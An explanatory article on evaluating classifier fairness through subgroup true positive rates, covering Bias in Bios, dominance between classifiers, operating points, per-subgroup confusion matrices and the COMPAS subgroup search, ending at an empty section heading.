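# Comparing Two Classifiers by Subgroup True Positive Rates When Neither Is Better for Everyone

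## What a subgroup true positive rate is, and how two classifiers can each be better for someone

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for emails, or surgeon, nurse or teacher for biographies. People who evaluate classifiers for fairness usually want to know whether the program works as well for one group as for another. A common measure is the true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, which is the share of people who truly belong to a class that the classifier assigns to it. A subgroup is a set of people who share a protected attribute, such as women, or a combination of attributes, such as women from poorer countries. A subgroup's true positive rate is the TPR calculated only for people in that subgroup.

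Choosing between two classifiers on these rates is easy when one has a higher rate for every subgroup, but often neither does. One may identify more of the female surgeons and the other more of the male surgeons, or one may be better on nurses and worse on teachers. Averaging all the rates will still produce a winner, but the average won't show which subgroups would have had a higher rate under the other classifier.

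### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 biographies, 100 of which belong to surgeons. These invented counts compare its labels with the truth:

| | Labelled surgeon | Labelled something else |
|---|---|---|
| Truly a surgeon | 70 true positives | 30 false negatives |
| Truly something else | 20 false positives | 880 true negatives |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. The TPR comes from the top row. The classifier found 70 of the 100 surgeons, so its TPR is 70%. The false positive rate is the share of non-surgeons wrongly labelled surgeons. It comes from the bottom row and is 20 of 900, or about 2%. Precision is the share of people labelled surgeons who are surgeons. It comes from the left-hand column and is 70 of 90, or about 78%.

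Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 95% in this example. But a program that never labelled anyone a surgeon would reach 90% accuracy on the same biographies, with a TPR of zero.

The TPR does not take false positives into account, so a program that labelled all 1,000 people surgeons would have a TPR of 100% for surgeons. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and lowering the threshold finds more surgeons but also produces more false positives. A high TPR for a single class therefore means little unless the false positives are checked too. When the classifier must give each biography exactly one label and the analyst checks the TPR for every profession, these errors lower the other TPRs. For example, a nurse wrongly labelled a surgeon is also a missed nurse, which lowers the TPR for nurses.

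### The gap and equal opportunity

Suppose 20 of the 100 surgeons are women and 80 are men, and the classifier finds 10 of the women and 60 of the men. Its TPR is 50% for women and 75% for men. The overall TPR is still 70%, which matches neither group's rate.

In symbols, let Y be a person's true class, Ŷ the class the program predicts and G the person's group. The TPR of group g in class y is a conditional probability, where the upright bar means "given":

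TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

The gap is one subgroup's TPR minus another's within the same profession. The gap for surgeons in the example, women's TPR minus men's, is −25 percentage points. The order of subtraction is a convention that varies across published work, so readers have to check it before interpreting the sign.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned this comparison into a fairness criterion. They considered predictions with two possible outcomes, one of which is the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan, getting into a college or receiving a promotion. If 1 stands for that outcome, a classifier meets their criterion, equal opportunity, when

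P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = 1)

for groups a and b. In other words, the TPR is the same for both. People who would repay a loan then have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, and the criterion places no requirement on people who would default. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, adds that the false positive rates must match as well. With many professions in play, an analyst can apply the equal opportunity test to one profession at a time.

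Supporters of equal opportunity argued for it partly by criticizing an older criterion, demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give the positive label to the same share of each group. A perfect classifier violates demographic parity whenever the share of people who truly belong to the positive class differs between groups, but it always satisfies equal opportunity because its TPR is 100% for every group. A useless classifier that rejects every applicant also satisfies equal opportunity, because its TPR is zero for every group. Equal opportunity limits the difference between the rates but not their level, which is a good reason to report the rates alongside the gap.

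### Why a missed positive matters

In hiring, a false negative is a suitable person whom the employer never meets. A report co-written by Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School described 27 million people in the United States who could capably fill open jobs but whose applications are usually rejected immediately (Harvard Gazette, *new study says hidden workers are being excluded*, 2021). That figure covers hiring practices in general, not just classifiers. In a dispute over screening software, a plaintiff alleges that tools from Workday, an employment software supplier, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Black job seekers who allege that Workday's tools discriminate are seeking a class action, with a hearing set for March 2027 (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege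 Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

Calculating a TPR from a count of rejections requires knowing which applicants were suitable, including those the software rejected. Researchers determine this in different ways. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of a job-matching system, counts the applicants who were hired as positives. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), on monitoring hiring systems after launch, uses a predefined assessment of who is qualified. The same formula can give different rates under these two definitions, because an employer may have passed over qualified people.

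In recruitment, applicants want the positive label, and *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes this as the usual setting for equal opportunity. The true positive rate needs only a small change when software ranks applicants instead of labelling them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) counts a suitable applicant as found if they rank in the top K.

An employer who looks only at the people the software selected can miss a subgroup's low TPR. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* trains a simple model on invented hiring data and reports its errors by gender. Converted into TPRs, the results are 81% for men, 74% for women and 64% for non-binary applicants. Precision ranges from 77% for women to 82% for non-binary applicants, who therefore have the best precision and the worst TPR. The employer would see that most of the few non-binary candidates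 selected were suitable, but would have to check the rejections to find the suitable ones the software missed.

### Bias in Bios

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the practice of comparing these rates one profession at a time. The motivation was recruiting. Recruiters often browse candidates' websites to find out their current occupations, and a classifier could do this for them.

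The authors collected 397,340 English-language biographies covering 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) down to rapper (1,406). They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that opened with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They took the correct occupation from that first sentence and gave the classifier only the rest of the text, so it might have to identify a nurse from sentences about her degree and her years in patient support. Because they inferred gender from pronouns, the data covers only women and men, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

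They compared three ways of representing the text. Bag-of-words records which words occur and ignores their order. Word embeddings turn each word into a list of numbers learned from how people use it elsewhere, and the classifier uses the average of these lists over the biography. The third was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in sequence. They trained one classifier with each representation on the whole text and another on the text without the person's first name and words such as *she*, *his* and *mr*. They then tested all six classifiers on 99,335 biographies not used in training.

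For every occupation they then set the gap (women's TPR minus men's) against women's share of that occupation. The correlations across the 28 occupations were as follows, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line:

| Text representation | With names and gendered words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

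The more an occupation leaned towards men, the worse these classifiers tended to be at finding the women in it relative to the men. In occupations that leaned towards women, men were usually the ones they missed. Deleting names and pronouns made the gaps smaller and left accuracy roughly where it was, a decent return on a crude intervention. The pattern survived, however. (A correlation measures how closely the gaps follow women's share and not how large they are, so the fall from 0.85 to 0.74 can't be read as the amount by which the gaps shrank.)

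Two further tests help to explain this. In the first, the researchers tested the classifiers trained on the full text on biographies altered only by removing first names and swapping the other gendered words for their opposites. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with bag-of-words, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network, so gendered words were directly influencing some predictions. In the second, they trained separate models to predict a person's gender from text without those words, using a sample balanced by gender and occupation, where random guessing would be right half the time. The bag-of-words model was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%. Words that remained, such as *women* and *husband*, were among the strongest clues. Evidently, biographies of women and men in the same occupation differ somewhat, whether they wrote them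 themselves or someone else did. The researchers suggest that women and men may present themselves differently or specialise in different areas of the occupation, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

### How a lower rate shrinks a minority

The correlation matters because of a small theorem in the same paper. Let a group make up a share π of a profession, and let the classifier's TPR be t for that group and u for everyone else, with t lower than u. By Bayes' theorem, the group's share of the people correctly identified is

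π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·u)

The denominator is a weighted average of t and u, so it is greater than t, which makes the whole expression less than π.

The proof works for a group of any size, but De-Arteaga and colleagues state the result for groups that make up less than half of a profession, because there the shrinkage worsens an existing imbalance. They call this compounding.

In the surgeon example, women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. The bag-of-words classifier, with names and gendered words left in, correctly identified 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men, so women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. A recruiter working from its output would start with a pool in which women's share was about a fifth smaller than among all the surgeons in the test set.

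The effect compounds if people pass through such filters more than once. Each pass at those rates multiplies the ratio of women to men by 54.5/71, or about 0.77, so a second pass would reduce women's share to roughly 9%. The imbalances also grew over time in the paper's more careful simulation of ten rounds, where the people correctly identified in one round became the candidates for the next and the gap in true positive rates depended on the group's current share. Few careers follow such a closed loop, so the simulation is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in any real labour market.

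### The dataset in 2026

Researchers still use Bias in Bios, now with language models in place of the 2019 classifiers. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) had each of 16 open models classify 30,000 of the biographies into the 28 occupations without any training examples. Gemma2-9B was the most accurate, at 74.6%, with a gender gap of 23.5%. Qwen3-8B had a smaller gap, 20.7%, but only 66.8% accuracy. The model with the smallest gap, 13.3%, had just 28.7% accuracy. These gaps measure how far the occupations predicted for women differ overall from those predicted for men, so they are not TPR gaps. Even a perfect classifier would show some difference, because women and men in the dataset hold different jobs.

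Other work stays closer to the original measure. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, use the gap in each profession to compare versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as it trains on machine-written biographies. They subtract women's rate from men's, the reverse of the 2019 convention. Their model chooses between only two professions at a time, the right one and a fixed alternative (nurse or physician, for instance). This is easier than picking one of 28, so their rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) narrows the task further, to attorneys and paralegals.

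### When one classifier is better for everyone, and when neither is

Each classifier has a list of TPRs, with one cell for each combination of profession and subgroup. The natural first check is whether one classifier dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every cell and better in at least one. Dominance comes from the study of decisions with several objectives. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) applies it to lists of group risks, where lower is better. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical imaging, states the same definition for scores where higher is better, as with TPRs.

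Two cells are enough to see how this works. Here are four invented classifiers and their TPRs for surgeons:

| Classifier | Women | Men | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 80% | −10 |
| Q | 75% | 80% | −5 |
| R | 78% | 74% | +4 |
| S | 72% | 72% | 0 |

Q dominates P because it does equally well for men and five points better for women, so on these rates nobody has a reason to prefer P. Classifier S is the only one that meets equal opportunity, yet Q and R both dominate it because each finds more women and more men. A classifier can therefore have no gap between groups and still be worse for both. A stricter relation, fairness-accuracy dominance, also requires the gap between groups to be no larger. Martinez and colleagues describe a classifier that no available alternative dominates as doing "no unnecessary harm", since any improvement for one group would have to make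 another worse off.

Neither Q nor R dominates the other, because R is better for women and Q is better for men. The two classifiers make their mistakes on different people, which doesn't mean anything is wrong with the data or the definition. Such differences arise easily when the same biography could fit more than one class. If two classifiers draw the line between physician and surgeon in slightly different places, one will tend to find more of the surgeons and the other more of the physicians.

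Dominance also becomes less likely as the number of cells grows, because a single cell where the generally weaker classifier has the higher true positive rate is enough to rule it out. Bias in Bios has 56 cells, one for each combination of 28 occupations and two genders.

When neither classifier dominates, ranking them requires a judgment about how much each subgroup counts. Ranking them by the total number of surgeons found also depends on such a judgment, because it weights each subgroup by its size. By that count, Q beats R if fewer than two-thirds of the surgeons are women. Someone who chooses R over Q will find three more of every hundred women surgeons but six fewer of every hundred men, and needs to be able to explain why that is better.

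## Building the table of rates and reading it profession by profession

To compare two classifiers, an analyst runs both on the same people and enters the true positive rates in a table, with a row for each profession and columns for the subgroups. In the invented example below, classifiers A and B each label 1,500 biographies as surgeon, nurse or teacher. The gap is the women's true positive rate minus the men's.

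| Profession | Women tested | Men tested | A: women | A: men | A: gap | B: women | B: men | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 100 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Nurse | 400 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.78 | +0.12 |
| Teacher | 250 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.72 | +0.10 |

It's easiest to compare A with B in each cell before looking at the gaps. Among surgeons, B finds 70 of the 100 women where A finds 60, and both find 320 of the 400 men, so B's gap is half the size of A's. Among nurses, both find 360 of the 400 women, but B finds only 78 of the 100 men where A finds 90. A has no gap for nurses, while B has a 12-point gap because it misses more men. Among teachers, B finds five more women than A and 20 fewer men. Overall, B is ahead in two cells, A is ahead in two, and they tie in two.

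The gaps alone would be misleading. B has a 10-point gap for surgeons and a 10-point gap for teachers, in opposite directions. B's gap for surgeons is smaller than A's because B finds more of the women. The gap for teachers is new and comes mostly from B finding fewer of the men.

Headcounts matter too. B's rate is 12 points below A's for male nurses and 8 points below for male teachers, but the test includes more male teachers, so the smaller drop affects 20 people and the larger one 12. It also helps to compare misses, since B misses 22 male nurses, more than twice as many as the 10 that A misses. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) repeats a warning from the US standards institute NIST that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. A fall from 99% to 98%, for example, doubles the number of people missed.

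### Choosing the subgroups, professions and test people

An analyst building the table must first choose its columns. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a proposal for short documents that describe how well a model works and for whom, illustrates the danger of looking at one attribute at a time with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company couldn't have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the women were all white and the Black workers were all men, so Black women such as Emma DeGraffenreid, a plaintiff, had no chance of a job. A table with one column for women and another for Black people can hide the same problem. Barocas and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for single groups and for their intersections.

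Subgroups multiply quickly when attributes are combined. Two genders and two levels of economic status make four subgroups, and adding five age bands makes 20. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIFair* that most common fairness measures compare only two groups, and that comparing every pair becomes unwieldy as groups are added. Four subgroups make six pairs, and 20 make 190. A table of rates is easier to extend, since each new subgroup adds only one column per classifier. But adding subgroups spreads the same people over more cells, and rates in small cells are unreliable.

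Analysts also have to assign each person to a subgroup. Test data often lacks subgroup labels, so analysts infer them from whatever is available, such as pronouns in Bias in Bios. Barocas and colleagues warn that inference introduces errors and that imposing labels on people raises ethical questions. If the errors are random, they put some people in the wrong column and make the subgroups' rates look more alike than they are.

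The analyst must also decide which professions to include as rows. When a classifier has only two possible outcomes, researchers usually report the TPR only for the advantaged one. Monnier and colleagues describe two ways to extend equal opportunity to many professions, which are to focus on one class or to require equality in all of them. A recruiter who only hires surgeons might prefer to focus on that class. But an analyst who kept only the surgeon row of the three-profession example would conclude that B is simply better than A, because all of B's losses are among nurses and teachers.

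The test should use people whose data neither classifier was trained on, and ideally they should resemble the people the classifier will be used on. Barocas and colleagues compare four sources: an existing dataset, data scraped from the web, data from the system's own use, and data collected directly from people. An existing dataset is the quickest and cheapest, while collecting new data gives the analyst the most control over who is included and lets people state their own group. Bias in Bios is scraped, so it covers people whose biographies appear on public web pages. An employer who screens CVs would learn more from its own applicants, provided it knows their true professions. If some of the "true" labels are wrong and nobody can tell which, careful design elsewhere won't make the results reliable.

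### Finding more people or just using the label more

The remaining choice is the operating point, the threshold or decision rule that turns a model's scores into predictions. Lowering the threshold raises the TPR but also produces more false positives.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, measured this trade-off in a model that detects abnormalities in chest X-rays. They kept the model's scores fixed and changed only the thresholds for five rare findings. The miss rate for those findings fell from 47.1% to 26.9%, which would look like a much better model in a table of TPRs. But flags for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. The test set contained only 56 rare findings in 1,500 X-rays, so more than nine in ten flags at the new thresholds must have been false. An intermediate setting kept most of the improvement (a 31.3% miss rate) with less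 than half the workload (18.2 flags per 100 X-rays). Pham and colleagues call the operating point "a clinical policy choice" and want it reported with the fairness results.

Each TPR therefore needs the false positive rate and precision beside it, for every subgroup. These rates can reveal problems in different subgroups. Mitchell and colleagues tested a program that detects smiles in photographs and found that its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher miss rate. An analyst who calculated only TPRs would have found the higher miss rate but overlooked the wrong labels among older men.

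Precision depends on how common the profession is. In the earlier example, where 100 of the 1,000 people were surgeons, precision was 78%. If only 10 of them had been surgeons, the same true and false positive rates would have produced 7 correct surgeon labels and 22 wrong ones, and precision would have dropped to 24%. When test data has an unrealistic mix of classes, Ferrer (2022) suggests in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* combining the error rates measured within each class with the class shares expected in use.

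### Comparing at the same false positive rate

To separate a better model from a more generous threshold, an analyst can set both classifiers to the same false positive rate and then compare their TPRs. Suppose the limit is 2% and the analyst has set aside 900 non-surgeons for tuning, separate from the test set. The analyst sorts each classifier's scores for those 900 people, places the threshold so that 18 of them score above it, and counts how many surgeons in the test set also score above it. Repeating this at other limits might give the following invented results for two classifiers, V and W:

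| False positive rate | V's TPR | W's TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | 50% |
| 2% | 70% | 66% |
| 6% | 76% | 78% |

V finds more surgeons than W at a false positive rate of 2%, and W leads by only two points at 6%. But if V's supplier had set its threshold for a 2% rate and W's supplier had chosen 6%, an unmatched comparison would put W ahead by 78% to 70%. Provost and Fawcett show a similar reversal in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, with three classifiers that are each best under a different limit. They conclude that one classifier is better outright only if it is ahead over the whole range. Otherwise the analyst has to decide how many false positives the job allows.

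Matching the overall false positive rate doesn't guarantee that it matches within each subgroup. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each with one threshold for all patients. In the two hospitals with recorded race, they found no statistically significant racial difference in how well any model ranked X-rays with a finding above X-rays without it. But the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding in one hospital and 6 in the other.

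This can happen when one group's scores run higher than another's, because the same threshold is then looser for that group. The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest TPR. Within each hospital, though, none of the racial differences in TPR was significant, so an analyst who compared only TPRs would have had nothing to report. (That isn't proof that the TPRs were equal, as Lotfinia and colleagues stress.)

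### When each person gets exactly one label

An occupation classifier that gives each biography one label can't predict one profession more often without predicting another less often, which limits how far it can inflate its true positive rates. The X-ray models don't have this limit because they can flag an extra finding without removing another. In the three-profession example, B mislabels 40 of the 400 female nurses and 45 of the 250 female teachers. Even if it labeled all 85 of them surgeons, its false positive rate for surgeons among women would be 85 of 650, or 13%.

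The limit on precision is much weaker. B correctly labels 70 women as surgeons. If all 85 errors also received that label, its precision for female surgeons would be 70 of 155, or 45%, and if none did, it would be 100%. B's table of TPRs is compatible with both values.

Most classifiers of this kind pick the profession with the highest score. This rule is an operating point even though it has no visible threshold, and Ferrer shows that it is the best one only when every kind of error is equally bad. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes changing it by multiplying each profession's score by a weight before picking the highest. Suppose a biography scores 0.40 for surgeon, 0.45 for nurse and 0.15 for teacher. The usual rule labels it nurse. A weight of 1.2 for surgeon raises the surgeon score to 0.48 and changes the label to surgeon. Raising that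 weight can only move people into the surgeon label, so in every subgroup the TPR for surgeons rises or stays the same, and the TPRs for nurses and teachers fall or stay the same.

Matching is harder with many labels. With 28 professions, there are 27 weights to set (only their ratios matter, so one can stay at 1) and 756 ways to mistake one profession for another. An analyst can treat each profession as a yes-or-no question and plot its TPR against its false positive rate to get an ROC curve. But *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (2025) notes that choosing the best operating points across several such curves remains a problem. The curves also treat the professions as separate, although changing the weight for surgeons also changes the results for nurses.

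The trade-off described in *Optimal Allocation and Volume under Surface* (2026) suggests a more practical test, which is to maximise one class's TPR while requiring minimum rates for the others. An analyst could set the weights so that each classifier finds at least 85% of nurses and 75% of teachers, then compare the highest TPR each can reach for surgeons.

Adjusting the models to a common false positive rate requires access to their scores. Kher and colleagues, for instance, made each of their language models answer with exactly one of the 28 occupation names. Someone who has only those answers can compare the models as they stand but can't make this adjustment.

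### Two checkpoints from one training run

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, used a real table of rates to show how hard it can be to say which model is better. The table covers the 28 professions in Bias in Bios and four subgroups defined by gender and economic status, which makes 112 cells for each model. Economic status here means whether a person's home country is wealthy, so it may be a poor guide to the person's own income. Earlier researchers had labelled it semi-automatically from the location in the biography's first sentence. Only about 30% of the biographies had labels for both attributes.

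The two models were checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Model 1 came from the ninth pass through the training data (the ninth epoch) and Model 2 from the fifth. They had the same settings and random seed, and neither had any treatment to reduce bias. Developers routinely choose between such checkpoints. These two came from work by Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) in *fairlib*, a software toolkit with a function for choosing the best epoch after training.

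The choice of model hardly matters for professors, since the rates differ little between the models or between the subgroups. Professors were by far the largest profession, with 21,715 of the 72,578 people in the labelled training data.

The models are harder to compare for DJs. Model 1 treats wealthier and poorer countries about equally but has a gap between women and men, while Model 2 has gaps on both attributes but appears to have a higher overall TPR. For paralegals, Model 2 has smaller gaps on both attributes, but its TPR is substantially lower in all four subgroups, so on these rates no subgroup has a reason to prefer it. This is levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making some groups worse off and none better off.

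Han and colleagues concluded that it was hard to tell which model was fairer or better without combining the cells into a single score. Even with only two professions, someone who wants the smallest gaps would choose Model 1 for DJs and Model 2 for paralegals, while someone who wants the highest rates would choose the reverse.

The DJ pattern in particular may be partly noise, because the labelled training data had only 244 DJs and the smallest subgroup made up about 2% of them. We also can't tell from the TPRs whether Model 2 recognises DJs better or just uses the label more often.

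### Publishing one confusion matrix per subgroup

A confusion matrix would help with that last question, and Han and colleagues advise researchers to publish one for each subgroup. Each matrix has a row and a column for every profession. Readers can use it to calculate TPRs, false positive rates, precision, accuracy and many other measures. Shen and colleagues built their toolkit on the observation that existing fairness metrics all start from confusion matrices. The entries also show how many people each rate is based on, which is an item on Han and colleagues' proposed reporting checklist.

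With C professions and G subgroups, the matrices contain G × C² numbers. For Bias in Bios that is 4 × 28², or 3,136, which is easy to publish as a file. Raw counts are hard to read when professions differ so much in size, so readers will usually want to divide each row by its total first. *Fair Enough* prints confusion matrices only for Model 1, so anyone who wants to check Model 2's results for DJs would have to run its public checkpoint.

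Many readers don't get rates for each profession. The results table for Bias in Bios in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), for example, has five numbers for each method: overall accuracy, accuracy for each gender, one TPR gap and one average of the gaps across occupations. Readers can't tell from these which professions were responsible for the gaps.

Matrices would also fill in what is missing from the three-profession example. Suppose the women's results were as follows:

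| True profession | Classifier | Labelled surgeon | Labelled nurse | Labelled teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| Surgeon | B | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Nurse | A | 6 | 360 | 34 |
| Nurse | B | 10 | 360 | 30 |
| Teacher | A | 9 | 41 | 200 |
| Teacher | B | 15 | 30 | 205 |

The TPRs are the same as before, but now we can see the false positives. A labels 75 women as surgeons, 15 of them wrongly, so its precision is 80%. B labels 95 women as surgeons, 25 of them wrongly, so its precision is 74%. B finds ten more female surgeons than A, but it also mislabels ten more nurses and teachers as surgeons. Among women, B's false positive rate for surgeons is 3.8%, compared with 2.3% for A.

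B may be better at recognising female surgeons, or it may just apply the label more freely. To find out, an analyst could raise A's weight for surgeons until it also mislabels 25 women, and see whether it then finds 70 of the surgeons or fewer. The matrices don't show which explanation is right, because each one records a single operating point. That is a good reason to follow Mitchell and colleagues' further recommendation to state the threshold and why the developers chose it, and ideally to let readers move it and watch the rates change.

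## Finding the subgroups where two similar-looking classifiers differ

A table of rates covers only the subgroups its maker thought to include. Two classifiers can have similar rates for every subgroup in the table and still make their mistakes on different people, who may share a trait the table leaves out.

One example is COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with whether each one reoffended within two years. In *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017) compared COMPAS with a much simpler predictor, the number of prior offences, which judges could have used before COMPAS. They studied the 6,150 defendants listed as Black or White in the data. They set the cutoffs at 5 for COMPAS and 2 for prior offences so that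 both methods labelled a similar share of people high risk (39% and 42%).

A positive here is a defendant who reoffends, so defendants want to avoid being labelled positive. A false positive is a defendant labelled high risk who does not reoffend.

| | Prior offences | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 66% |
| True positive rate | 56% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 25% |
| Precision | 62% | 65% |

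The two methods gave different labels to 32% of the defendants, almost 2,000 people, even though these totals are similar.

### How similar totals can hide so much disagreement

When two classifiers disagree and there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right. COMPAS was 2 percentage points more accurate than the count of prior offences. The 32% of defendants on whom they disagreed must therefore consist of roughly 17% for whom only COMPAS was right and 15% for whom only the count was right, which almost cancel out in the overall accuracies.

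The accuracy figures alone are consistent with any rate of disagreement from 2% to 70%. COMPAS misclassified 34% of defendants and the count misclassified 36%. The two would disagree on 2% of defendants if the count also misclassified everyone COMPAS did, and on 70% if they never misclassified the same person.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) extends this limit to any number of classifiers. If r out of K classifiers are wrong about a person, then r × (K − r) pairs of them disagree. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people, and lower when the classifiers all fail on the same hard cases.

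Singh and Castillo's own classifiers mostly failed on the same cases. They built 78 similarly accurate models to predict reoffending among people leaving prison in Catalonia, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts, but they disagreed mostly about people close to the decision threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their design may have limited how much the models differed, because they required every model to lower a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation and selected models with similar error rates across groups.

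Researchers call such disagreement between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a borrower whom one model turns down and an equally accurate one would approve. Even a small change in the training data can produce a lot of it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models to score applicants to a selective US university, using the same method but one year of past applications for the first model and two years for the second. Across 19,545 new applications the average scores were practically identical, at 5.4822 and 5.4821 on a scale of 1 to 10. Yet 73.2% of applicants got a different score from each model, with an average difference of 1.49 points across all applicants. (A ten-point scale offers more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no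 label, so this figure isn't comparable with the 32% for COMPAS.)

The amount of disagreement evidently varies widely, so an analyst has to measure it by running both classifiers on the same people and counting how often their labels differ. But the analyst can't tell from this count alone who is affected.

### Measuring how far the gap changes

Chouldechova and G'Sell wanted to find the groups of defendants for whom the choice of method changed the racial gap in false positives. For each method, the gap is the false positive rate for Black defendants minus the rate for White defendants. Their measure, Δ (delta), is the gap under one method minus the gap under the other:

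Δ = (FPR for Black − FPR for White, using prior offences) − (FPR for Black − FPR for White, using COMPAS)

Economists call this kind of quantity a difference-in-differences. A negative Δ means that using the count of prior offences instead of COMPAS moves the gap in favour of Black defendants.

Only the people on whom the two methods disagree affect Δ. To see why, take the Black defendants who did not reoffend. Let p₀₁ be the share whom only the count labels high risk, p₁₀ the share whom only COMPAS does, and p₁₁ the share whom both do. The false positive rate is then p₀₁ + p₁₁ for the count and p₁₀ + p₁₁ for COMPAS. Subtracting one from the other removes p₁₁ and leaves p₀₁ − p₁₀. The same holds for White defendants, so

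Δ = (p₀₁ − p₁₀ for Black defendants) − (p₀₁ − p₁₀ for White defendants)

The gaps keep their signs because two gaps can be the same size but favour opposite groups. If the gap is +10 points under one method and −10 under the other, subtracting the absolute sizes gives zero, while subtracting the signed gaps gives a difference of 20 points.

### Splitting people into groups automatically

Because subgroups multiply so quickly, Chouldechova and G'Sell automated the search with a tree that repeatedly divides people in two:

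1. **Test.** For each candidate variable, such as age or sex, test whether Δ differs between its categories by more than chance would explain. Choose the variable with the strongest evidence.
2. **Split.** Divide that variable's categories into the two sets that best fit the data.
3. **Stop.** Repeat within each new group until a further split would leave too few people, or until no variable passes the test (with a correction for testing several variables).
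4. **Prune.** Undo any split that is statistically clear but too small to matter in practice.

The test is quick because it fits the statistical model only once per group, assuming nothing varies within it, and then checks whether the people in any category depart from that assumption. The candidate variables don't have to be ones that either classifier uses, so an outsider can run the search on a proprietary product, given its predictions, the true outcomes and some facts about the people.

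A second example from the same paper shows why pruning is useful. The researchers trained two models on US census data for 32,561 people to predict who earned over $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as approval for an imaginary loan. One model used race and marital status and the other did not. The tree divided people with no education beyond high school into three groups, with Δs of 0.001, 0.006 and −0.006. These differences passed the test because each group contained thousands of people. Pruning merged the three groups because the differences were too small to matter to a lender.

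### The seven subgroups in the COMPAS data

For the defendants, the candidate variables were age band, sex, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and three counts of juvenile offences. The tree used only the first three of these variables and ended with seven subgroups:

| Subgroup | Defendants | Did not reoffend | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 | 1,054 | 405 | −0.178 |
| Men 25–45 | 2,802 | 1,408 | −0.086 |
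| Men over 45, misdemeanour | 424 | 297 | +0.024 |
| Women under 25 | 256 | 153 | +0.057 |
| Women 25–45 | 704 | 422 | +0.059 |
| Women over 45 | 259 | 198 | +0.068 |
| Men over 45, felony | 651 | 400 | +0.113 |

The two classifiers differed most among men under 25. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS was much more likely to label Black men high-risk than White men, while the gap was close to zero when the count of prior offences was used. In five of the other six subgroups, using the count instead of COMPAS moved the gap in the opposite direction. The average of the seven values, weighted by the number of people in each subgroup who did not reoffend, is only about −0.03, which barely reflects the large difference among young men.

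Reoffending was more common in some subgroups than in others, and Chouldechova and G'Sell accept that this partly explains why false positive rates vary between subgroups. But different reoffending rates can't explain a difference between the two methods within one subgroup, because both methods labelled the same people.

The result for young men doesn't prove that the count treats them better. They have had less time to build up a record, so a cutoff of two prior offences may label few of them high risk, even among those who go on to reoffend. A judge choosing between the methods would also need the true positive rates for young men.

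### Using the search for true positive rates

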